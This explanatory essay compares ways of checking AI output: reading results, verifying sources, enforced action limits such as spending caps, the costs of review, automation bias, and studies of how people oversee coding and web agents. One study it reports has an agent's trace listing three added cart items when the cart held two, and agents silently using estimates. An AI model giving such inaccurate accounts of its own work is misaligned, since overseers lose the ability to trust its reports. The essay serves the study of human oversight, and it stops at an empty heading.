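# Choosing how to check AI output: inspection, source verification and enforced action limits

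## What are the three ways of checking an AI system's work?

AI systems make mistakes, and users have to find those mistakes or keep them from doing damage. A chatbot may add up a column of figures wrongly or cite a document for something the document does not contain. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, can also email the wrong person or spend money badly. People deal with this in three main ways. Direct inspection means examining the result itself, which includes running or testing it. Source verification means comparing a claim with the document or record it is supposedly based on. An enforced action limit is a restriction outside the model that blocks an action, or makes it impossible, regardless of the model's output.

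Unlike inspection and source verification, an action limit can work perfectly without anyone learning whether the AI system did its job well. It belongs here because, like them, it stops errors from causing losses, and an organisation may have to choose between tightening a limit and paying someone to read the output. When the same piece of work passes through several checks or limits, each one is called a layer.

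### The supplier example

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to find a supplier of latex-free gloves. The agent visits six suppliers' websites and writes a report comparing them. The report makes 40 claims, each citing a web page. The agent then orders 500 boxes from the supplier it ranks first, at £4.20 a box, for a total of £2,100.

The manager starts by reading the report. She can check whether it answers her question, whether the comparison includes all six suppliers, and whether 500 times £4.20 is £2,100. For this she needs only the report and her own knowledge of the clinic. But a false price looks the same as a true one, so she can't tell from the report whether the supplier charges £4.20.

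To check the £4.20 price, she has to open the supplier's page. She may find that the price is £4.80, or that £4.20 applies only to orders above 1,000 boxes. That settles one claim and leaves 39 others. She still won't know from the page whether the agent overlooked a cheaper seventh supplier or whether the clinic needs 500 boxes.

The clinic's purchasing account rejects any order above £2,500. If the agent enters 5,000 boxes instead of 500, the total comes to £21,000 and the order fails, even if nobody has read the report. The cap would not stop an order at the wrong price, because 500 boxes at £4.80 cost £2,400, or an order for £2,100 worth of latex gloves.

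The manager could instead have written "spend no more than £2,500" in her instructions, but that would be a request, which the model might fail to follow. Instructions also tend to leave things out. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) give the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They call for an authorisation layer that turns such requests into permissions a machine can enforce, with named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time.

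### Timing, object and effort

Someone sets the spending cap before the agent starts, and the cap takes effect when the order reaches the purchasing account. Inspection and source verification need a finished report, so they happen before the order only if the agent waits for them. A manager who reads on Friday about an order that went out on Tuesday may still be able to cancel it, but she had no part in the decision. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that a person has no control when an agent asks permission for an irreversible act it has already committed, because the request is only a notification.

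*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who similarly separates design time, run time and inspection time. She adds that a monitor can look at every output or only at samples, and can do so always or only when an affected person asks. The cap is set at design time and takes effect at run time. The manager could do her reading at run time or long afterwards, and she could check all 40 claims or only five.

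The layers also apply to different things: inspection to the result, source verification to a single claim, and the cap to an action. This matters because an error in one of these places may not show up in the others. For example, the report may correctly recommend 500 boxes while the tool call (an agent's request to do something outside itself, here the order) contains the number 5,000. Zhu and Cai note that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch this kind of error. They argue that showing people every tool call doesn't solve the problem either, because the one call that matters may be among hundreds.

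A simple rule can test an order total without any information about the goods, because the total is a number, but an instruction like "choose the best supplier" gives the rule no number to test. Zhu and Cai find that automatic checks are strongest where the system's state has a fixed structure, as with database fields and transaction receipts. They doubt that any single test can capture a goal like making a document accurate. This is the main reason why limits apply to actions, while readers judge quality.

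Inspection and source verification take a reader's time with every new report, and whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm an error would do. A limit takes effort mostly once, from whoever writes the rule, though someone still has to raise the cap when the clinic has a good reason to spend £3,000. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs, falls between those checks and a limit because software enforces the pause but a person has to judge each time.

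### Four rates

Any of these layers can let a bad output through or stop a good one. Suppose a checker reviews 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before any checking, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the check detects, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the share it fails to detect, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The same definitions apply to an action limit, with harmful and harmless actions replacing wrong and correct outputs.

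The 25% miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepted, 5 of 20. Only about 6.5% of the accepted outputs are wrong, because the checker accepted 77 in total. If the supplier report had the same 20% error rate, 8 of its 40 claims would be wrong, and a manager with this catch rate would find 6 and miss 2.

The AI system's error rate also affects how likely a rejection is to be correct, even if the checker's skill stays the same. Suppose the same checker reviews 1,000 outputs from a much better system, with an error rate of 2%. He catches 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, but also rejects 98 of the 980 sound ones, so 98 of his 113 rejections are false alarms.

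Psychologists use this way of counting in signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In this account, a checker gathers clues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in. A checker who steps in on slight evidence will catch more errors but also reject more sound work. A catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well someone checks, since a checker who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

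A check's catch rate also depends on the type of error. The clinic's cap stops every order with an extra zero if the original order was above £250, but it misses orders for the wrong gloves at a normal price.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

A harm is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort and expense; otherwise it is irreversible. A wrong sum in a draft is reversible. The glove order is reversible until the supplier ships it; after that, the clinic may have to pay for the return or may have to keep the 500 boxes. An email that discloses a patient's records is irreversible as soon as the recipient opens it. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup. Reversibility therefore depends on circumstances and timing as well as on the act.

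A late check can still be useful if the harm is reversible, but otherwise the check has to come before the agent acts. Irreversible harm therefore favours enforced limits on the agent's actions, or requiring it to stop and wait.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

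These figures are rough. Claude did the classifying, privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and the sample covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often revert a bad change. The figures also count calls rather than whole tasks. If the supplier task takes 60 tool calls, 59 may be harmless lookups and one the payment. Less than 2% of the calls would then be hard to reverse, but every run of the task would include the payment.

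### Bainbridge and the trouble with monitoring

People had trouble checking machines long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers handled routine control and a person stayed on hand for emergencies. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who only watch also lose the skill they need to take over.

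Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule the computer. She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same irony in today's AI, for instance in some areas of medical diagnosis, where the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

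The half-hour figure is of little use to the clinic manager, because she reads a report for twenty minutes rather than watching a dial all night. The problem of grounds does apply when she asks whether the agent's ranking of suppliers is better than her own would have been. It mostly disappears when she asks whether the price is £4.20, because she can check that on the supplier's page, however clever the agent is.

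Bainbridge also described an early form of the action limit. She wrote that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She discussed safeguards against operators' mistakes, starting with simple hardware interlocks, and generally preferred to check the effects of actions because this requires no assumptions about the operator's strategy. A spending cap likewise checks the amount spent, regardless of how the agent decided on the order.

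Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, instead blamed poor design, above all machines that give people too little feedback while things go well, so that they are unprepared when the equipment reaches its limits. He is probably right that better feedback would help operators notice trouble, but it is less clear that it would help them decide whose judgement to trust.

### Automation bias and overreliance

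People also tend to trust machines too much. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the report leaves out a supplier's three-week delivery time, and the manager never thinks to ask about it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving the supplier that the agent wrongly ranked first.

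*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software, apparently because they had stopped looking for errors themselves. The software helped a great deal when it was right, but the results show that a person with a machine can do worse than the person alone.

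Complacency, a related idea, means paying less attention to a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are at the end of a shift. The manager is therefore more likely to miss an error in her twentieth report if the first nineteen were good.

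Overreliance, the narrower term, means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Automation bias is one cause, and haste or ignorance of the subject can be others. When the checker is a person, the miss rate measures overreliance directly.

### What counts as human oversight

Laws and company policies usually use the term "human oversight", which covers some of this checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, gives a working definition: one or more people deliberately monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Their aim is to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task far enough. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS,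 2025) applies a similar test and asks for a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

Both definitions require more than a signature on a report. The overseer needs to understand when something is wrong and have the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Direct inspection and source verification fit the definition of oversight whenever checking is someone's assigned job. It is less clear whether the spending cap does. In Lauber-Rönsberg's account of the EU's AI Act, the oversight measures that a developer builds into a system can include operational constraints, a description that seems to fit a spending cap. Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's working group on definitions took a narrower view. The group held that design and organisation make oversight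 possible but are not themselves oversight, which is the last layer of risk mitigation and depends on the others. On that view, the clinic's cap is a safeguard, and oversight begins when someone has the job of noticing that the agent's orders keep hitting the cap and the authority to find out why.

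## When is a check worth its cost?

Factories faced this question long before AI, when deciding whether to test parts from suppliers. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple answer based on three numbers: the share of parts that are defective, the cost of inspecting one part, and the cost of a defective part that gets through.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

SPC for Excel's quality-control newsletter *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) recommends dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the finished product if the part is bad. If the share of defective parts is above that ratio, the company should inspect every part; if the share is below it, the company should inspect none. An inspection costs the same whether or not the part is bad, while skipping it costs, on average, the repair bill times the chance of a defect. If the parts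 are all alike, the cheaper option for one part is the cheaper option for all of them, so inspecting half can't cost less than the cheaper of inspecting all or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even defect rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. The company tested them all anyway and lost almost $0.30 on each, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The store's actual rate was 0.1%, twice that, so it should have checked every transaction.

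According to SPC for Excel, the rule rests on four assumptions: the calculation covers one kind of part; the company tests the finished product before passing it on; a defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does; and replacement parts are available. The defect rate also has to be stable, and a company that stops inspecting must still look at enough parts to know that it is. Michel Baudin's Blog (2017) describes the corresponding practice in factories, which accept shipments from trusted suppliers unchecked and inspect every unit from new ones.

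AI outputs fit these assumptions badly. A wrong price in the clinic's supplier report won't cause a later test to fail, and the clinic may overpay for a year without noticing. A missed error then has to be measured by the harm it does, which is harder to estimate than a repair bill. The error rate may also change, since the vendor can replace the model and the manager can start asking harder questions.

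The all-or-none result also requires that inspecting one item gives no information about the others. If the manager finds that the agent misread one row of a price table, she has reason to doubt the other rows. She can therefore check a few rows and use the results to decide whether to check the rest, so checking only some rows can be better than checking all or none.

### Checkers who miss errors

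Deming's inspector finds every defective part, but people who check AI output miss some errors. Let p be the error rate, d the catch rate, c the cost of one check, and L the loss that catching an error avoids, after subtracting the cost of putting the error right. A check then pays on average when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check costs £4 (five minutes of someone's time at £48 an hour), a missed error costs £500, and 2% of outputs are wrong.

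| Catch rate | Average saving per check | Saving minus £4 cost | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £8 | £4 gain | 1% |
| 40% | £4 | £0 | 2% |
| 20% | £2 | £2 loss | 4% |

Deming's original rule, which assumes a perfect inspector, would put the break-even error rate at 0.8%. For a reviewer who catches one error in five, the break-even rate is 4%. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore doesn't know whether their work is worth its cost, even if it knows the other three numbers exactly.

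False alarms add to the cost. Let f be the false alarm rate and F the cost of one false alarm, such as the time spent redoing sound work. The check now pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

If the false alarm rate is 10% and each false alarm costs £20, false alarms add an average of £1.96 to the cost of each check. The reader who catches 80% of errors still saves £8 per check, at a total cost of £5.96. But the check loses money if a false alarm costs more than about £41, perhaps because it holds up a customer's order.

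By the same formula, a check can stop being worth its cost when the AI system improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, an equally good reviewer has fewer errors to find, so the average saving drops to £4, while the check and its false alarms still cost almost £6. A more thorough check may not be worth its cost either. At the original 2% error rate, if a second five minutes raises the catch rate from 80% to 90%, it saves only another £1 and costs another £4.

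### How hard people look

The catch rate depends on how closely readers choose to look, though the formula treats it as fixed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by getting it right. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where earlier experiments had found that people put in more mental effort for higher rewards. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it on people working with an AI system.

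In five studies, a total of 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, so that a wrong answer appeared as a line running through a wall.

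On the small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line is much less work than solving the maze. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce it. When the researchers turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw that version.

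In the fourth study, 114 participants worked on hard mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. An error in a maze is obvious once someone traces the path, and the explanations were designed to expose it. An AI system's explanation of a wrong supplier ranking could be easy to read without revealing the mistake.

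The findings also suggest that a check can be worthwhile for an organisation but not for the person doing it. The organisation loses £500 if an error gets through, but an employee who faces no consequences loses only the five minutes spent checking. If people weigh costs and benefits as Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, that employee will tend to skim. Making the check easier helps both. If a better layout cuts its cost from £4 to £1, the break-even error rate for a reader who catches 80% of errors falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the reader has less reason to skip the check.

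### The break-even point of a limit

With an enforced limit, by contrast, most of the cost comes at the start. Suppose a company pays £2,000 to set up a rule on its agent's actions. One action in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful action costs £5,000. The rule blocks 95% of harmful actions but also 1% of harmless ones, each of which costs £10 in delay and extra work.

On average, the rule prevents £4.75 of harm per action (0.001 × 0.95 × £5,000) and causes £0.10 of disruption (0.999 × 0.01 × £10). The net saving is £4.65 per action, so the company would recover its £2,000 after about 430 actions and be about £44,500 better off after 10,000. If a person approved each action for £4 and caught 80% of the harmful ones, they would prevent £4 of harm per action, so the company would only break even, however many actions there were.

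Whether a limit is worth its cost depends heavily on how many orders the agent places. At 50 orders a year, the savings from a custom-built rule would take more than eight years to cover its cost. If the bank already offers a spending cap and setting it takes £20 of someone's time, the savings cover that cost by the fifth order. Each limit also needs some upkeep, which raises the break-even point.

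A limit that blocks too much harmless work may never recover its cost. If this one blocked 10% of harmless actions and each blocked action cost £50, the disruption would cost about £5 per action. That is more than the limit saves by preventing harm, so every further action would add to the loss. The 95% figure also depends on whether the rule covers the harm in question, as with the clinic's spending cap.

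A worthwhile limit can look like a waste of money. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 65% chance that the first 430 include none. A manager who looks back at that point will probably see £2,000 spent, some annoyed staff and no harm prevented. When a single loss could ruin the organisation, it may also be sensible to pay more for protection than the average loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

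Limited evidence suggests that human checking makes up most of the cost of running agents. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, attributes figures for one banking customer-service agent to the consultancy McKinsey. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, made up 20 to 25%. These figures are second-hand and cover a single agent, and the article does not explain how McKinsey measured them.

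If the figure is roughly right, halving the price of the model would cut that bank's variable costs by only 10 to 12.5%, while halving the oversight would cut them by 35% or more. That gives the bank a strong reason to replace approvals with limits where it can. But the oversight isn't necessarily wasteful, because a £4 check that saves £8 is worth buying even if it is most of the bill. Pan argues that banks should look for evidence of where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He accepts that some checkpoints may have to stay for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

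### When reviewers run out of time

So far the calculation has assumed that an organisation can do every check worth doing, but it may run out of reviewer time first. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this as a constraint that the number of outputs times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. If 200 reports a week need five minutes each, the work takes almost 17 hours, and a reviewer with 20 hours can read them all. At 300 reports, the work takes 25 hours, so she must either leave 60 reports unread or cut her time to four minutes each.

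The shortage also changes what a check costs. If checking any of the 300 reports would save at least the £4 spent on it, the real cost of reading one is the saving she loses by not reading another. A check that saves £8 is a bad use of her time if it displaces one that would have saved £30.

Reviewers who have less time per item may also do worse work. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours for each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

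Naito then asks how long an organisation can stay within the constraint. Suppose the total reviewing load grows at a compound yearly rate g, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity each year, equal to a share a of the starting capacity. Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load. The load catches up with capacity at the time t, in years, when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

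t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t).

The left side grows linearly, while the right side grows more and more slowly. So if g is above zero, the load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the starting margin.

Without hiring, the formula reduces to t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g). At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity gives ln(2) / ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load gives only 11.4 years. Steady hiring helps somewhat. An organisation that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds a tenth of that starting capacity each year lasts about 3.9 years instead of 2.6. Halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining, whatever the starting margin.

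The conclusion depends on capacity growing more slowly than the load. If capacity compounds at least as fast, the load never catches up. Naito doubts that a trained workforce could grow that quickly. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray describes work by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who worry that AI is taking over the entry-level tasks through which people learn to check. If they are right, the supply of skilled reviewers could shrink.

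Automated checking might compound fast enough, but Naito replies that a person who is accountable for a decision would still have to check the automated checker. This argument is persuasive where the law requires someone to answer for each decision, but less so where an organisation only wants fewer errors, since it can measure what share of errors the checker catches in a sample and decide whether that is good enough.

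The model applies only when four conditions hold: errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a human reviewer or the organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit material. Patent offices, courts and academic journals meet all four. The clinic manager's case fails the fourth, because she decides how many reports to request.

Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and the 30% growth rate is an illustration. The concern is based partly on a surge in applications to Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month's figure is weak evidence of yearly growth.

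Naito's proposed remedy resembles an action limit but applies to people who submit material. An institution would cap its reviewers' weekly hours and score each submission on features a machine can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. Submitters who exceed their allowance, or whose material scores as unusually heavy, would have to wait. Like a spending cap, the scheme doesn't require anyone to judge the content.

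The cap protects the reviewers' hours but doesn't by itself shorten the queue. If demand keeps compounding, the institution must admit an ever smaller share of it or let the backlog grow. In a simulation with assumed inputs, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most simulated cases lost that advantage if the effect on load wore off within about six years. People may also find ways around the scheme. When the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

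### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

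The company roughly met the target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI tools had written about 90% of all pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

Human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

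These figures suggest that total commented review grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. In terms of Naito's constraint, the company stayed within its capacity by sending people a smaller share of the work and, apparently, by accepting less careful review of much of that share.

The available quality measures changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because more lenient review would keep it high.

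This was one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Broader data suggest that review is getting lighter at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell in data from 224 organisations. They also fell on pull requests with no trace of AI use, so AI-written code cannot fully explain the decline, though busier reviewers might.

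*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular code repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. The true share of unreviewed changes may be lower, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a record.

The flat revert rate at the company that He and colleagues studied has at least three possible explanations. Human review may have caught few serious errors, in which case dropping some of it saved money. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. Or the extra errors may still be in the code, where they will cause problems later. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to count the errors that its human and automated reviewers caught before and after the change.

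## When can people judge a result by looking at it?

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take several minutes with a pencil, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in seconds. If the product is 8,051, the answer is correct whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. Direct inspection works well here because the result contains everything needed to check it.

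### Results that are easier to check than to produce

The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, meaning information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less effort than it took to find. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, mentions certificates for optimisation problems, equations and prime numbers. But a certificate confirms only one claim. If an agent draws up a nurses' rota for the clinic, the manager can confirm from the rota that every shift has a nurse and that no nurse has two shifts at once, but not whether a cheaper rota exists.

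Consistency checks are easy to run, but passing one doesn't prove that a result is correct. If the debits and credits in a set of accounts don't match, something is wrong, but they will still match if the AI system leaves out a payment altogether.

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, check a formal proof step by step and reject it if any step fails. An AI system can therefore write a proof thousands of lines long without anyone having to read it, but someone still has to read the statement it proves. *Automation and Validation* gives an example from formally verified collision-avoidance software, which its author looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The guarantee covered only objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, which real aircraft never do.

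People can also judge visible properties directly, such as whether text overlaps on a web page or a chart lacks a label. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends visual previews and interactive summaries for this reason, especially for people who don't program. A preview can show whether the "Pay" button is in the right place, but not what happens to the customer's card details after they click it.

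Running a program is another form of direct inspection. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. A failure means the program or the test is wrong, while a pass covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI tool for code, so the tool writes both. The tests are then not independent evidence, because an agent that has misunderstood the request can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

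### Giving people less to read

Coding agents tend to write long changes, so researchers have proposed giving people something shorter to judge. A programmer could read an assertion, a line of code that states a condition the program's output must meet, instead of the whole program. The computer can then test that condition every time the program runs. As with a formal proof, the person only has to check that the statement is right.

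In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and asked whether each assertion was correct. About half of the assertions were wrong.

Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they did better than guessing but missed about half of the errors. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

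One of the functions returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates, so it failed on correct answers whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Of the participants who saw it, 10% noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Participants also spent longer on the wrong assertions they caught, an average of 123 seconds, than on those they accepted, an average of 97 seconds. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the condition, participants judged less accurately than with a complete explanation, and they felt more confident than participants with no explanation.

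The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to see.

### Three studies of a web-using agent

Unlike an incorrect assertion, many of an agent's errors aren't visible in its output. A report can leave out the cheapest supplier or depend on an unstated assumption and still read well. Many agents therefore come with a trace, a record of the agent's steps for the person overseeing it.

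*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology company.

In the first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a pizza to a shopping cart, list a recipe website's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of twelve at the ticket comparison.

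In six of the ticket attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items when the cart contained only two.

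These error rates are for a person and an agent working together, so they don't measure the share of the agent's errors that people caught. Every participant had a full record of the agent's steps, so the study also can't show how much the record helped. But even with it, many participants missed errors that changed the answer.

The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study compared three summaries that the researchers made by hand. A flowchart laid out the agent's steps in order. A written summary described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

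| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the evidence that it works better is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so six verdicts separate the best summary from the worst. Each summary also came with different tasks, and the specification may have had easier ones.

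Many participants said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan will not show that mistake. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

The third study tested a new display that linked the specification to the full trace, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web.

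When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Whether a difference of 41 seconds is large depends on how much the times vary anyway. An effect size called Cohen's d expresses this by dividing the difference between two averages (M₁ and M₂) by the standard deviation s, a measure of typical spread:

d = (M₂ − M₁) / s

Here s is about 62 seconds, so d is −41/62, or about −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, so Hedges' g multiplies it by a correction factor. For the 26 judgements in this comparison, the factor is about 0.97, which gives g = −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 in either direction is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

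Accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one (g = 0.18). The averages in the paper imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, and that the small gain came from two fewer false alarms. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers placed them by hand to match the trace, so a requirement got a tick whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

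With 12 people, all three effects are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true effects that fit the data, are −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, −1.54 to 0.12 for time and 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence. The display could therefore have made accuracy moderately worse or much better. The interval for time includes zero, meaning no effect, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. The calculations for time and confidence also treat several judgements by the same person as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The false confidence is a good reason to test such displays before relying on them, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

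### Tests that miss the fault

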